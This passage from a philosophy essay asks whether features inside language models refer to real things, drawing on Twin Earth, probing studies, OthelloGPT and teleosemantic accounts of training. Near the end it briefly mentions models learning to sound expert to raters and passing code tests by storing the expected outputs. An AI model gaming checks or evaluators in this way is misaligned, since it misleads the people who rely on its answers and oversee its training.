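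Inheritance is harder to apply to honesty than to a bridge. A feature for the topic of honesty should be active on the paragraph about the clerk who admits his mistake, but none of the words there refers to honesty. The feature would have to get its reference from honest behaviour, through its effect on what people write. That behaviour is spread across countless people and events, and many stories about it describe people who never existed. A feature for the model's own honesty would also have to apply the property to a speaker that no earlier author had written about.

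### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but thinks a chain of uses leaves too much unexplained. The chain connects the word "Paris" to the city, but it doesn't explain how a model picks out the French capital in one sentence and the town in Texas in another.

Rhee proposes that reference depends on a *referential profile*, an organised set of ways people identify something, distinguish it from other things and correct each other about it. The profile of Paris includes descriptions, memories, inferences and feelings. A geography lesson and a conversation about the Louvre draw on different parts of this profile, but both are about the same city.

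People's profiles of Paris leave traces in what they write, and a model can learn from these traces even though it has no memories of the city. "Paris" often appears near "Seine", "Louvre" and "capital", and if these relations recur in enough different contexts, training turns them into stable numerical relations. Because a model has a limited number of dimensions, each profile must be spread over many of them and may overlap with others. Rhee regards features for particular entities and directions related to emotions as indirect evidence of such profiles, and claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference.

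This describes a language model better than one vector for each name does. It also suggests that a single labelled feature may be only part of what represents Paris, which fits how larger autoencoders split features such as the one for San Francisco. But the profile inside a text-only model consists of relations learned from text, and the relations-only view predicts the same features. Only the history of the text can make the profile about Paris rather than about a pattern in writing. Rhee's account therefore explains how a model could organise inherited reference more than why it inherits any.

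### A "water" feature on two planets

Putnam's thought experiment shows how much the inheritance view depends on history. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a text-only model. All the training text comes from a time before chemistry, and the two collections are identical letter for letter. The developers also use the same architecture, the same random starting values and the same order of texts, so both carry out the same calculation:

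θ(Earth) = *T*(*D*, *s*) = θ(Twin Earth)

Here θ is the model's weights, *T* is the training procedure, *D* is the text and *s* is all the other settings. Models with identical weights produce identical activations for every input. If researchers on both planets train the same autoencoder in the same way, they will find the same "water" feature. It will be active on the same passages, and strengthening it will have the same effects.

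But if features inherit reference, the two features refer to different liquids. The table lists three other ways the same weights could arise.

| Origin of the weights | Inherited referent of the "water" feature |
|---|---|
| Training on text from Earth | H₂O |
| Training on text from Twin Earth | XYZ |
| Training on half the documents from each planet | Indeterminate |
| Training on Earth, followed by copying to Twin Earth | H₂O, at least initially |
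| A random accident | None |

If the dominant source determines reference, further training of a copied model on Twin Earth text could gradually change a feature's referent to XYZ. Weights that arose by accident have no referent to inherit, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reaches a similar conclusion about an accidental duplicate of a language model.

No experiment on the weights could distinguish these cases. A researcher from Earth who labelled the feature "water" in both models would be right only about the Earth model, and could discover the mistake only by learning where the training data came from. That origin would also determine when the feature misrepresents something. If both models processed a description of a Twin Earth lake, their activations would be identical, but the feature would misrepresent the lake only in the Earth model.

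Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a language, English*, whose texts have the same syntax and statistical properties as English texts but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible in English. This argument has some force against an account that relies on such sensitivity, but less against inheritance in general, because people on Earth and Twin Earth would also learn to use "water" in the same way, and externalists don't conclude that either group's word lacks a referent.

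The drawback of this reply is that, on the inheritance view, reference becomes irrelevant to predicting a model's behaviour. The Earth model and its twin will give the same answer to every question about water, even though their features refer to different liquids. Knowing that the Earth model's feature refers to H₂O therefore doesn't help predict what the model will do.

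## The case that features refer by mirroring the structure of the world

Features might refer to things partly because the model's internal states share the structure of those things. A road map represents Portugal partly because its dots are arranged like the towns, and a model's internal states might represent Portugal in the same way, even if the model has only ever received text. On this view, reference depends on something inside the model, whereas inherited reference depends on a history that leaves no trace in the model's weights.

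### What a structural correspondence is

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a way of assigning internal states to outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Let *V* be a set of internal states with a relation *R*, and let *D* be a set of things with a relation *S*. A mapping *f* from *V* to *D* is a structural correspondence if, for any two states *a* and *b* in *V*,

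*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

For example, *V* could contain a model's activations for the names of towns, *R* could be "lies further along a certain direction than", and *S* could be "is north of". *R* and *S* can be different kinds of relation because only the pattern has to match. Matches in real networks are imperfect, so researchers measure how close they are, often with a correlation.

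Besides a match in structure, most philosophers require that the system use the match and that the match help explain why the system succeeds at some task. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections to each other. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short route before the rat moves. If the connections didn't match the layout of the rat's surroundings, the route would be bad.

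A feature would therefore refer through its position among other features. This resembles the relations-only view, but adds that relations inside the model match relations outside it, and that features refer because of this match.

### Why text might be enough

Søgaard appeals to such matches in replying to the octopus argument, and some of the evidence comes from a study of colour terms he worked on with the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. His reply starts from the premise that the world has its own structure, which affects what people write about it. Neighbouring towns share rivers, railways and weather, so their names appear in similar sentences. A model can predict those sentences better by arranging the towns internally as they are arranged on the ground.

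Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's vectors, unlike a classical program's symbols, are not arbitrary, because patterns in language shape their positions. If those patterns reflect the world, the positions can too.

The view also avoids a problem for theories based on correlation. People mostly write about coconuts when there are none nearby, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is present. A map can represent a town without changing whenever someone visits it. The view can explain error too, since a map that puts Lisbon east of Madrid misrepresents both cities.

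### Colour terms

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether text-only models arrange colour words as people perceive colours. The researchers compared BERT and two similar models with CIELAB, a space in which distances between colours correspond to differences that people see. Its three coordinates are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The researchers gave each of the 18 most common colour terms a position in CIELAB, based on how 51 English speakers had named 330 colour samples.

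To get activations for a colour term, they put it in 366 sentences, such as one saying that a skirt is red, and averaged the results. They then tested whether colours that look more alike also have more similar activations. The rank correlation for BERT reached 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means BERT's activations and the colour space gave the same answer about which of two pairs of colours was more similar about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

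A second test fitted a linear map from activations to colour coordinates. Its score was the share of variance the map explained, minus the share it explained after the researchers shuffled the colours. BERT scored 0.76. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.72 on this test and 0.23 on the rank correlation. Simple counts of which words occur together scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the linear map. These margins are small, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode the colour space markedly better.

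They also found that colour terms that appear in many fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. We would expect this if the match comes from how people use the words. Neither test examined whether the models use the arrangement.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and each person's year of death, from the activation on the last token of the name. On names left out of the probes' training, probes on the largest Llama 2 model reached an *R*² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. More flexible probes did hardly any better, so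 the information was available along directions in the model's activations.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn to assign each country its average coordinates, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random predictions score 0.5. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

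*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) later strengthened the worry by repeating the analysis with word vectors that don't change with context. GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in a name, record only which words tend to occur together. Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places that share a name. The table compares both kinds of vector with two language models on the same places and people.

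| Source of the vectors | *R*² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | *R*² for year of death | Median error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

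The comparison favors the article vectors, because a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. Even so, it shows that a high *R*² doesn't require anything like a map. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz also found that the names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "centred", one of many words that are evidence of longitude without stating it.

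Barenholtz then held out whole continents, a harder test than holding out single countries. Probes on every set of vectors, including Llama 2's, did worse than guessing the average location. But when he removed everything from Llama 2's activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore encodes some geography beyond country membership and beyond what the fixed word vectors supply. Barenholtz tested only the smallest Llama 2 model, and larger models may do better.

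### A board that the text never shows

Board games allow a cleaner test, because researchers know the exact state of the game after every move. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers retrained the model without any of the games that began with a particular one, the rate was still 0.02 per cent, so memorising games can't explain the result.

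Nonlinear probes predicted the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probes' output matched a different board, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on that board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the same kind of change by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. Without any change to the activations, the model made an average of 2.72 errors in predicting the legal moves on the new board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Li and colleagues' earlier method reduced this to 0.12, and the added vector reduced it to 0.10. Li and colleagues' interventions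 had worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which suggests that the model applies something like the rules to its record of the board.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often settled on legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, although editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They report that the models learned similar board features, which could be matched without supervision to the real layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

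The Othello work is the best evidence that training on sequences can produce a structure that the model uses but that isn't explicit in the sequences. It helps less in deciding whether such structures refer to the world. The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so the board can never differ from what the record implies. Computers also generated the 20 million games, so there were no actual discs for the model's states to be about.

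### Three activations and three cities

Newman's objection is that correspondences are too common to determine reference. Suppose a model's activations for "Lisbon", "Paris" and "Warsaw" have projections of 1, 4 and 9 on some direction. A researcher notices that the numbers increase from west to east and labels the direction "longitude". But the numbers also increase from south to north and in alphabetical order, so they match all three orderings equally well.

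More cities would help with this part of the problem. Adding Athens, which comes first alphabetically but lies east of Paris, would separate longitude from alphabetical order. With thousands of places, a close match to longitude is very unlikely to be an accident.

More cities don't help with invented relations like the one between the spoons. We could assign the activation of 1 to Paris, 4 to Warsaw and 9 to Lisbon, and invent a relation that puts the cities in that order. There are six ways to assign three activations to three cities, and we can invent a relation for each. For *n* cities, the number of assignments is

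*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1

so ten cities already allow 3,628,800. Adding data makes the list of correspondences longer.

Søgaard's restriction to relations that people recognise would exclude the invented one. Williams instead asks which correspondence the system uses.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams separates use into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* requires later processing to respond to the relations among the internal states. For example, even if the colours of neurons matched the arrangement of objects in a room, they wouldn't represent the room, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

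*Success relevance* requires that the system do better at its task because its internal relations match the outside ones. Distances between states in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its own states, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog gets its food. This condition also excludes the invented relation between Paris, Warsaw and Lisbon, since matching it wouldn't help a model answer anything.

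Williams applies the conditions to an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on how language models name capital cities. After an example about France and Paris, the researchers asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation that changed the word it was on course to output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu".

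If one vector leads from many countries to their capitals, later processing appears to respond to a relation between activations and not just to each activation separately. This is incomplete evidence of causal sensitivity. The added vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it moved the right city up the list of likely answers without putting it first. The vector for turning verbs into the past tense worked more often. Williams also has to speculate that the model finds the difference between its activations for France and Paris and applies it to Poland. The experiment shows that adding the vector can change the model's output, but not that the model computes the vector by comparing those activations.

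Evidence about success is even weaker. The vector helps the model correctly answer "Warsaw", but this could be because it matches the actual relation between countries and capitals, or because it matches the way writers pair the names of countries and capitals. Williams thinks the choice depends partly on what counts as success for a particular model, which he determines from how developers trained it.

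The other cases meet the conditions to different degrees. OthelloGPT meets them best, because changing its internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules require. The colour study provides no evidence that the model uses the structure. For dates, Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron in Llama 2 at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book appeared, and the predicted decade changed. This shows that one neuron affects the prediction, but they didn't test whether a better match to real dates improved the model's answers.

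Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing whether mirroring the world helps a model succeed, in this case with places. As Williams describes the experiment, they used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two smaller models, then moved the activation for each city towards or away from its true coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. A better match to geography therefore went with better answers, but the researchers didn't compare its effect with that of a better match to the text.

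### When text is the thing mirrored

The hardest rival explanation accepts that a model's features match the world and that the model uses them. It holds that the features mirror patterns in text, and that they match the world only because those patterns do. The reason is that structural correspondences can be chained. If *f* maps features to words and preserves relations, and *g* maps words to things and also preserves relations, then the combined mapping

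*g*(*f*(*a*))

preserves relations from features to things. Any model that captured the patterns in travel writing would end up with a rough map of the world, even if it used only the patterns.

Recent mathematical work has made this rival more precise. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the months form a circle in language models. They begin with the observation that how often two months occur together in text, relative to how common each one is, depends mainly on the time between them:

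*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that months *i* and *j* appear near each other, *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities, and *C* is a function of distance around the calendar. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such counts have these coordinates, up to a rotation:

(*a*₁ cos θ, *a*₁ sin θ, *a*₂ cos 2θ, *a*₂ sin 2θ, …)

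The angle θ increases by 30 degrees with each month of the year. The first two coordinates trace a circle, with April opposite October, and the later ones add smaller oscillations. The formula closely fits both simple word vectors and the activations of a large language model. The same approach explains why linear probes can recover the locations of cities.

Supporters of the mirroring view can also use these results. The circle still appeared, at moderate vector sizes, after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. "Snow" and "harvest", for instance, tend to appear with different months, so they carry information about the calendar even when no sentence mentions two months together. The seasons are a common cause of these patterns in the text, which makes it less odd to say that the circle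 represents them.

Simple word vectors support analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada, 2025) discusses the finding that such analogies remain even after the relevant word pairs are removed from the text. It explains this by assuming that words have yes-or-no attributes that affect which other words occur near them. If being a capital city is such an attribute, perhaps because capitals often appear near words like "embassy" and "parliament", a capital vector could arise without any stored list of countries and capitals.

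### Where text and fact disagree

To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the patterns in text differ from the facts. Williams suggests pairs such as Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos, which probably occur together more often than Australia and Canberra or Nigeria and Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities match the actual capitals more closely, and in a separate run make them match the most common pairings. The first adjustment should improve performance more if the model uses the actual relation between countries and capitals, and the second should improve it more if the model uses the pairings.

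For a model trained only to predict text, Williams would measure improvement by how well the model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. Such a model could still use the facts as an intermediate step. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the right capital and then choose a plausible wrong answer.

The experiment would rule out only a simple version of the rival explanation, one based on how often pairs of words occur together. Sydney may be the city that occurs most often near "Australia", but most writers follow "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a longer pattern in text matches the facts where a count of pairs does not. If the rival explanation can include patterns of any length, it can account for whatever a text-only model has learned, because all of it came from text.

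Barenholtz recommends a test that makes this harder, using items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. For example, researchers could train a model on documents that all place an invented town on the wrong coast of a country, but give train times, weather and an hour of sunset that fit the opposite coast. If the model's activation for the town lay near the opposite coast, and moving it there improved predictions about new journeys, the model would have done more than copy the stated location. The town's true position would explain the improvement, because one arrangement of places accounts for the trains, the weather and the sunset.

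A defender of the rival view could still call this arrangement an efficient summary of the text. The two sides would then agree about the model's internal structure and its effects, but disagree about whether the structure's function is to match places or to match what people write about them.

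## The case that training gives features the function of tracking the world

Whether a feature's function is to match places or to match what people write about them depends on what gives a feature its function. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, function comes from history, and a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Applied to a language model, this means that a feature's function depends on why training produced the feature and kept it.

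### The frog and the fly

Cappelen and Dever illustrate functions with the usual example, the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive and so explains why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart malfunctions if it stops pumping but not if it pumps silently.

Functions solve a problem that troubled earlier theories based on information. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state *r* carries the information that *p* only if, given certain background conditions,

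*P*(*p* | *r*) = 1

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that this leaves no room for error, because *p* is true whenever a state carries the information that *p*. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If it carried the information that *p* at that point, it misrepresents when it later occurs and *p* is false.

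In the best-known illustration, a frog snaps its tongue at little black things that fly past. Suppose that one internal state triggers the snap. The state correlates with little black things in general, but frogs kept the habit because those things were usually flies, which fed them. On the account that Williams takes from Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, snapping succeeds only when the frog catches a fly, or at least something nutritious. If someone flicks a black bead past the frog, the state becomes active as it would for a fly and so misrepresents the bead.

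A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The alarm state may correlate poorly with actual predators, but it still represents them, because detecting real predators kept the animals alive.

The theory was developed for animals, and language models did not evolve. Shea's version is easier to apply to them because it includes three processes that can make a behaviour persist: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that a state's function also depends on the parts of the system that use it. In the frog, the mechanism that controls the tongue works properly only when the state coincides with food.

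Jerry Fodor objected that selection doesn't settle content this precisely. If all the little black things in a pond are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at little black things behave the same way and survive equally well. Williams answers that being black did nothing for the frogs, so it doesn't help explain why the habit persisted. This rules out "little black thing" but leaves "fly" and "food" as candidates. Language models present a similar choice between the facts and several things that usually agree with them.

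### Three conditions for a language model

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions under which part of a language model represents a property of its input.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Researchers test this by training a probe to predict the property from the activations.
- **Use.** The model uses that information in its task. Researchers test this by altering the activations and measuring whether performance gets worse.
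- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. One way to test this is to edit them until the probe reads a value the input doesn't have, and see whether the model goes on as if the input had it.

Suppose the input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the property is whether the subject is singular or plural. A probe should classify the subject as plural. Erasing this information from the activations should make the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and editing the activations so that the probe outputs "singular" should make the model write "is". The edits that made OthelloGPT choose moves for a different board were similar, since they made its internal record of the board inconsistent with the actual moves.

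Goldstein and Levinstein also use OthelloGPT, in a broader survey of theories of representation. They draw five conditions from the literature: a state must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five. But meeting these general conditions doesn't determine what a particular state represents, and they leave open exactly which things in the world language models represent.

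Harding's tests have a similar gap. A drop in performance can only be measured against a task, and according to Williams, Harding is content to let researchers choose the task. This causes no problem in the keys example. But suppose researchers edit a feature that helps a model answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. The same edit counts as making the model worse at geography if the chosen task is naming capitals, and worse at continuing sentences about Poland if the task is predicting text. Williams wants the model's training history to determine the task instead.

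### From predicting text to telling the truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can satisfy two conditions for reference. Their internal states must carry information about the world through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier to meet. What people see and do influences what they write, so text carries traces of the world. Some of these traces are in word order, as when Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. A model's connection to coconuts passes through other people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's connection to uranium does too.

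The second condition is harder because of how pretraining works. In this first and longest stage of training, the model's loss on each token is

loss = −log *P*(actual next token | preceding tokens)

The formula has no term for truth, so training on a false sentence makes the model more likely to predict the false word. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's *proximate function* and regard its standard of success as internal to language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise says that a function involving the world is hard to find in this stage of training.

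Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training gives a language model a further, *ultimate* function of stating facts correctly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each of a set of prompts, including factual questions with one true answer. People rank the answers by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training favours true answers because they are true. In a 2026 blog post, they extend the argument to internal states, claiming that these states persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that helps the model answer truthfully.

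They also think, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough in board games. The frog helps explain why this is possible. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the frog's state is about flies because detecting flies helped frogs leave more offspring. Similarly, a loss that depends only on text could produce a state whose function is to track a board, if the model predicts the next move by tracking the board. The 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies similar reasoning to language models generally, and says that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

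This argument is weaker outside games. Recorded Othello moves always follow the rules of the game, but writers make mistakes about the world. Where they do, a model that predicted text according to the facts would have a higher loss than one that reproduced their mistakes.

The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* also proposes that a prompt can give a model functions. For example, a prompt might list a few colour words with their codes, such as "red" and [255, 0, 0], and ask for the code for "cyan". Whether the answer is right depends on the colour, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model temporarily acquires a function that involves the world. They cite evidence that learning from a prompt works like training, even though the weights don't change. But this is the weakest of their three proposals, because the prompt sets a standard for the answer without providing any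 feedback that could select for meeting it.

### Image models without the function

If reference depends on the kind of training, adding images isn't enough for a model to refer. In the same 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from pictures and their captions. Training makes the vectors for a picture and its own caption more alike, and the vectors for mismatched pairs less alike. CLIP therefore connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in this training that would give CLIP the function of getting the facts right, so they consider it and the image generator DALL-E 2 poor candidates for reference. A text-only chatbot trained for truthfulness would be a better candidate.

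They say the same of the language model in SayCan, a robot that follows spoken requests. When someone asks for an apple, the language model lists steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples can't have given the model's features a function.

The verdict on SayCan follows directly from the theory, but the verdict on CLIP is open to doubt. People who caption photographs have usually seen what is in them. If they regularly called wolves "huskies", CLIP would learn to do the same, but a chatbot would also learn that mistake from raters who made it. So both kinds of training depend on what people believe about the things in question. The remaining difference is that developers ask raters to judge truth, while nobody asks captioners to judge anything. It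 is not obvious why that instruction should decide whether a model's states refer to wolves.

### Warsaw after the capital moves

Williams uses an imaginary case to separate the standard set by text from the one set by the facts. In it, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it continues to answer "Warsaw".

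For a model that has only gone through pretraining, the answer is not an error. Suppose that 90 per cent of new sentences that begin "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw" and 10 per cent with "Kraków". If a model gives Warsaw a probability of *w* and Kraków the rest, its average loss at that point is

−0.9 ln *w* − 0.1 ln (1 − *w*)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when *w* is 0.9. A model that gave Kraków, the correct answer, a probability of 99 per cent would have an average loss of about 4.15, which is much worse by the standard of pretraining.

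After fine-tuning for truthfulness, the same answer is an error, even though Warsaw was still the capital during the fine-tuning. Answers about capitals earned rewards then because they were true, just as snapping earned the frog food because the black things were flies. Once the capital has moved, the model is in the same position as the frog when it snaps at a bead.

History can therefore make a difference between models with identical weights, as it does for the "water" features on Earth and Twin Earth. If one model reached its weights through fine-tuning and the other, by an improbable coincidence, through pretraining alone, only the first would misrepresent Poland. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses an extreme case, Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but with no past. Classical teleosemantics implies that his states have no content,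 which many philosophers find hard to accept. Shea's theory requires less than an evolutionary history, but training must still supply the history that gives a model's states their functions.

### What raters reward

A weakness of the argument is that the reward comes from people, or from a network that imitates them, and they reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. Because human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe about a system's behaviour in order to interpret their feedback.

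The table shows how three possible standards judge the answer "Warsaw".

| Situation | What people write | What raters believe | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital, and everyone knows it | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The capital has moved to Kraków, and hardly anyone has heard | Correct | Correct | Error |
| The capital has moved, and the raters have heard but most writers haven't | Correct | Error | Error |
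| The capital hasn't moved, but the raters believe a rumour that it has | Correct | Error | Correct |

When the raters haven't heard about the move, or believe the rumour, their beliefs don't match the facts, and the reward depends on their beliefs. This is awkward for Williams and for Coelho Mollo and Millière. The reason for saying that the frog's state is about flies was that the frog's habit persisted because the things it caught were flies, not because they were black. By the same reasoning, a model's habit of answering "Warsaw" persisted because raters believed the answer.

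A defender can reply that the raters believed Warsaw was the capital because it was. If Kraków had been the capital all along, the raters would have believed that, and training would have favoured "Kraków". Their beliefs are an intermediate step, and explanations of this kind usually have such steps. Flies helped frogs only through digestion, for example, but nobody concludes that the frog's state represents the chemistry of its stomach.

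This reply is stronger for some subjects than for others. Raters who consult an atlas will usually reward the right capital, but a rater who can't follow a long medical argument may reward whichever answer sounds more expert. A model could then do well by learning what sounds expert. Fine-tuning may therefore set a standard close to the facts for capitals and close to raters' impressions for difficult medicine. A defender can accept this, since the argument is only that the facts help to explain the rewards, but then no general conclusion about fine-tuned models follows.

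### From the whole model to one feature

Even if a model has the function of answering truthfully, its features may have other functions. An animal's heart helps it find food, but finding food isn't the heart's function. Williams likewise argues that knowing the task of a whole model doesn't tell us whether a structure inside it tracks the facts or the text.

Suppose a fine-tuned model has one feature that follows which city people most often call a country's capital, and another that reduces the first feature's influence on topics where popular belief is unreliable. Together they could make the model's answers more accurate, but the first feature would still have the function of tracking what people say, so it would not be wrong after the move to Kraków. Raters may also prefer confident answers, in which case fine-tuning could strengthen a feature for a confident tone that is unrelated to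 the facts.

Another difficulty is that pretraining comes before fine-tuning on human ratings, so fine-tuning can't explain why a feature exists if it formed during pretraining. GPT-2 and Pythia were never fine-tuned on human ratings, yet researchers have found features in these models for sentiment and for the locations of places.

It might still explain why they remain. In biology, a trait can acquire a new function after it evolves. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly, and they now have both functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that useful states persist through fine-tuning fits this pattern.

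But persistence is weaker evidence of selection in a neural network than in an animal. Mutations tend to degrade a trait that no longer helps, as they did the eyes of cave fish, so a complex trait that survives for a long time has probably been useful. Training changes a parameter θ, in its simplest form, by

Δθ = η · ∂*R*/∂θ

where *R* is the expected reward and η is a small fixed number. If changing θ makes no difference to the reward, θ stays as it is. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which makes features even more likely to survive by default. A feature for Polish cities could therefore come through fine-tuning unchanged without having contributed to a single true answer.

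Researchers could look for better evidence by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning selected a feature for its information about capitals, removing the feature during fine-tuning should lower the reward on questions about capitals, and training should then tend to rebuild it or something that does the same job. This result would be more convincing on questions where common belief is wrong and the raters know better, because a feature that only tracked common belief wouldn't help there.

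### Answers that software can check

Developers now also train many models on tasks whose results software can check. A program can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391, or run tests on code that a model has written. The reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, which removes the main weakness of training on ratings.

Code gives the clearest case. Whether a program crashes depends on what happens when a computer runs it, regardless of what anyone expected. If training rewards a model for working code, and a feature helps by becoming active on code that would crash, there is a good case that the feature's function is to track crashes. Its activation on working code would then be an error, judged by what happens outside the text when the code runs. This could apply to the "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, although the experiments on it don't show that training selected it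 in this way.

This standard depends on how good the check is. If a model can pass the tests by storing the expected outputs, training rewards that as much as a correct program. A question about geography needs an answer key that somebody has to write, and after the move to Kraków, training with an old key would still reward "Warsaw". This kind of check therefore only moves the dependence on belief from the rater to whoever wrote the key. In arithmetic the check is very reliable, but the facts concern numbers, and a feature for divisibility by three wouldn't show that a text-only model can refer to a bridge or a city.

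Tools can make a model's training depend on changing facts about the world. Suppose a text-only model learns to answer questions about the weather by querying a thermometer, which returns the text "19". The reward for a correct answer then depends on the actual temperature. But the thermometer tracks the temperature, and a feature in the model may only have the function of copying the number it receives. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the language model, a part that makes plans, or the whole arrangement of model and tools. They suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

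They see a closer connection in recent robots, such as those that use Google's Gemini Robotics models, which are trained on images, language, the robot's own position and records of its movements. Some internal states in these systems persist because they help the robot produce a particular result. This is closer to the frog's situation than anything in a chatbot's training, but these models aren't text-only.

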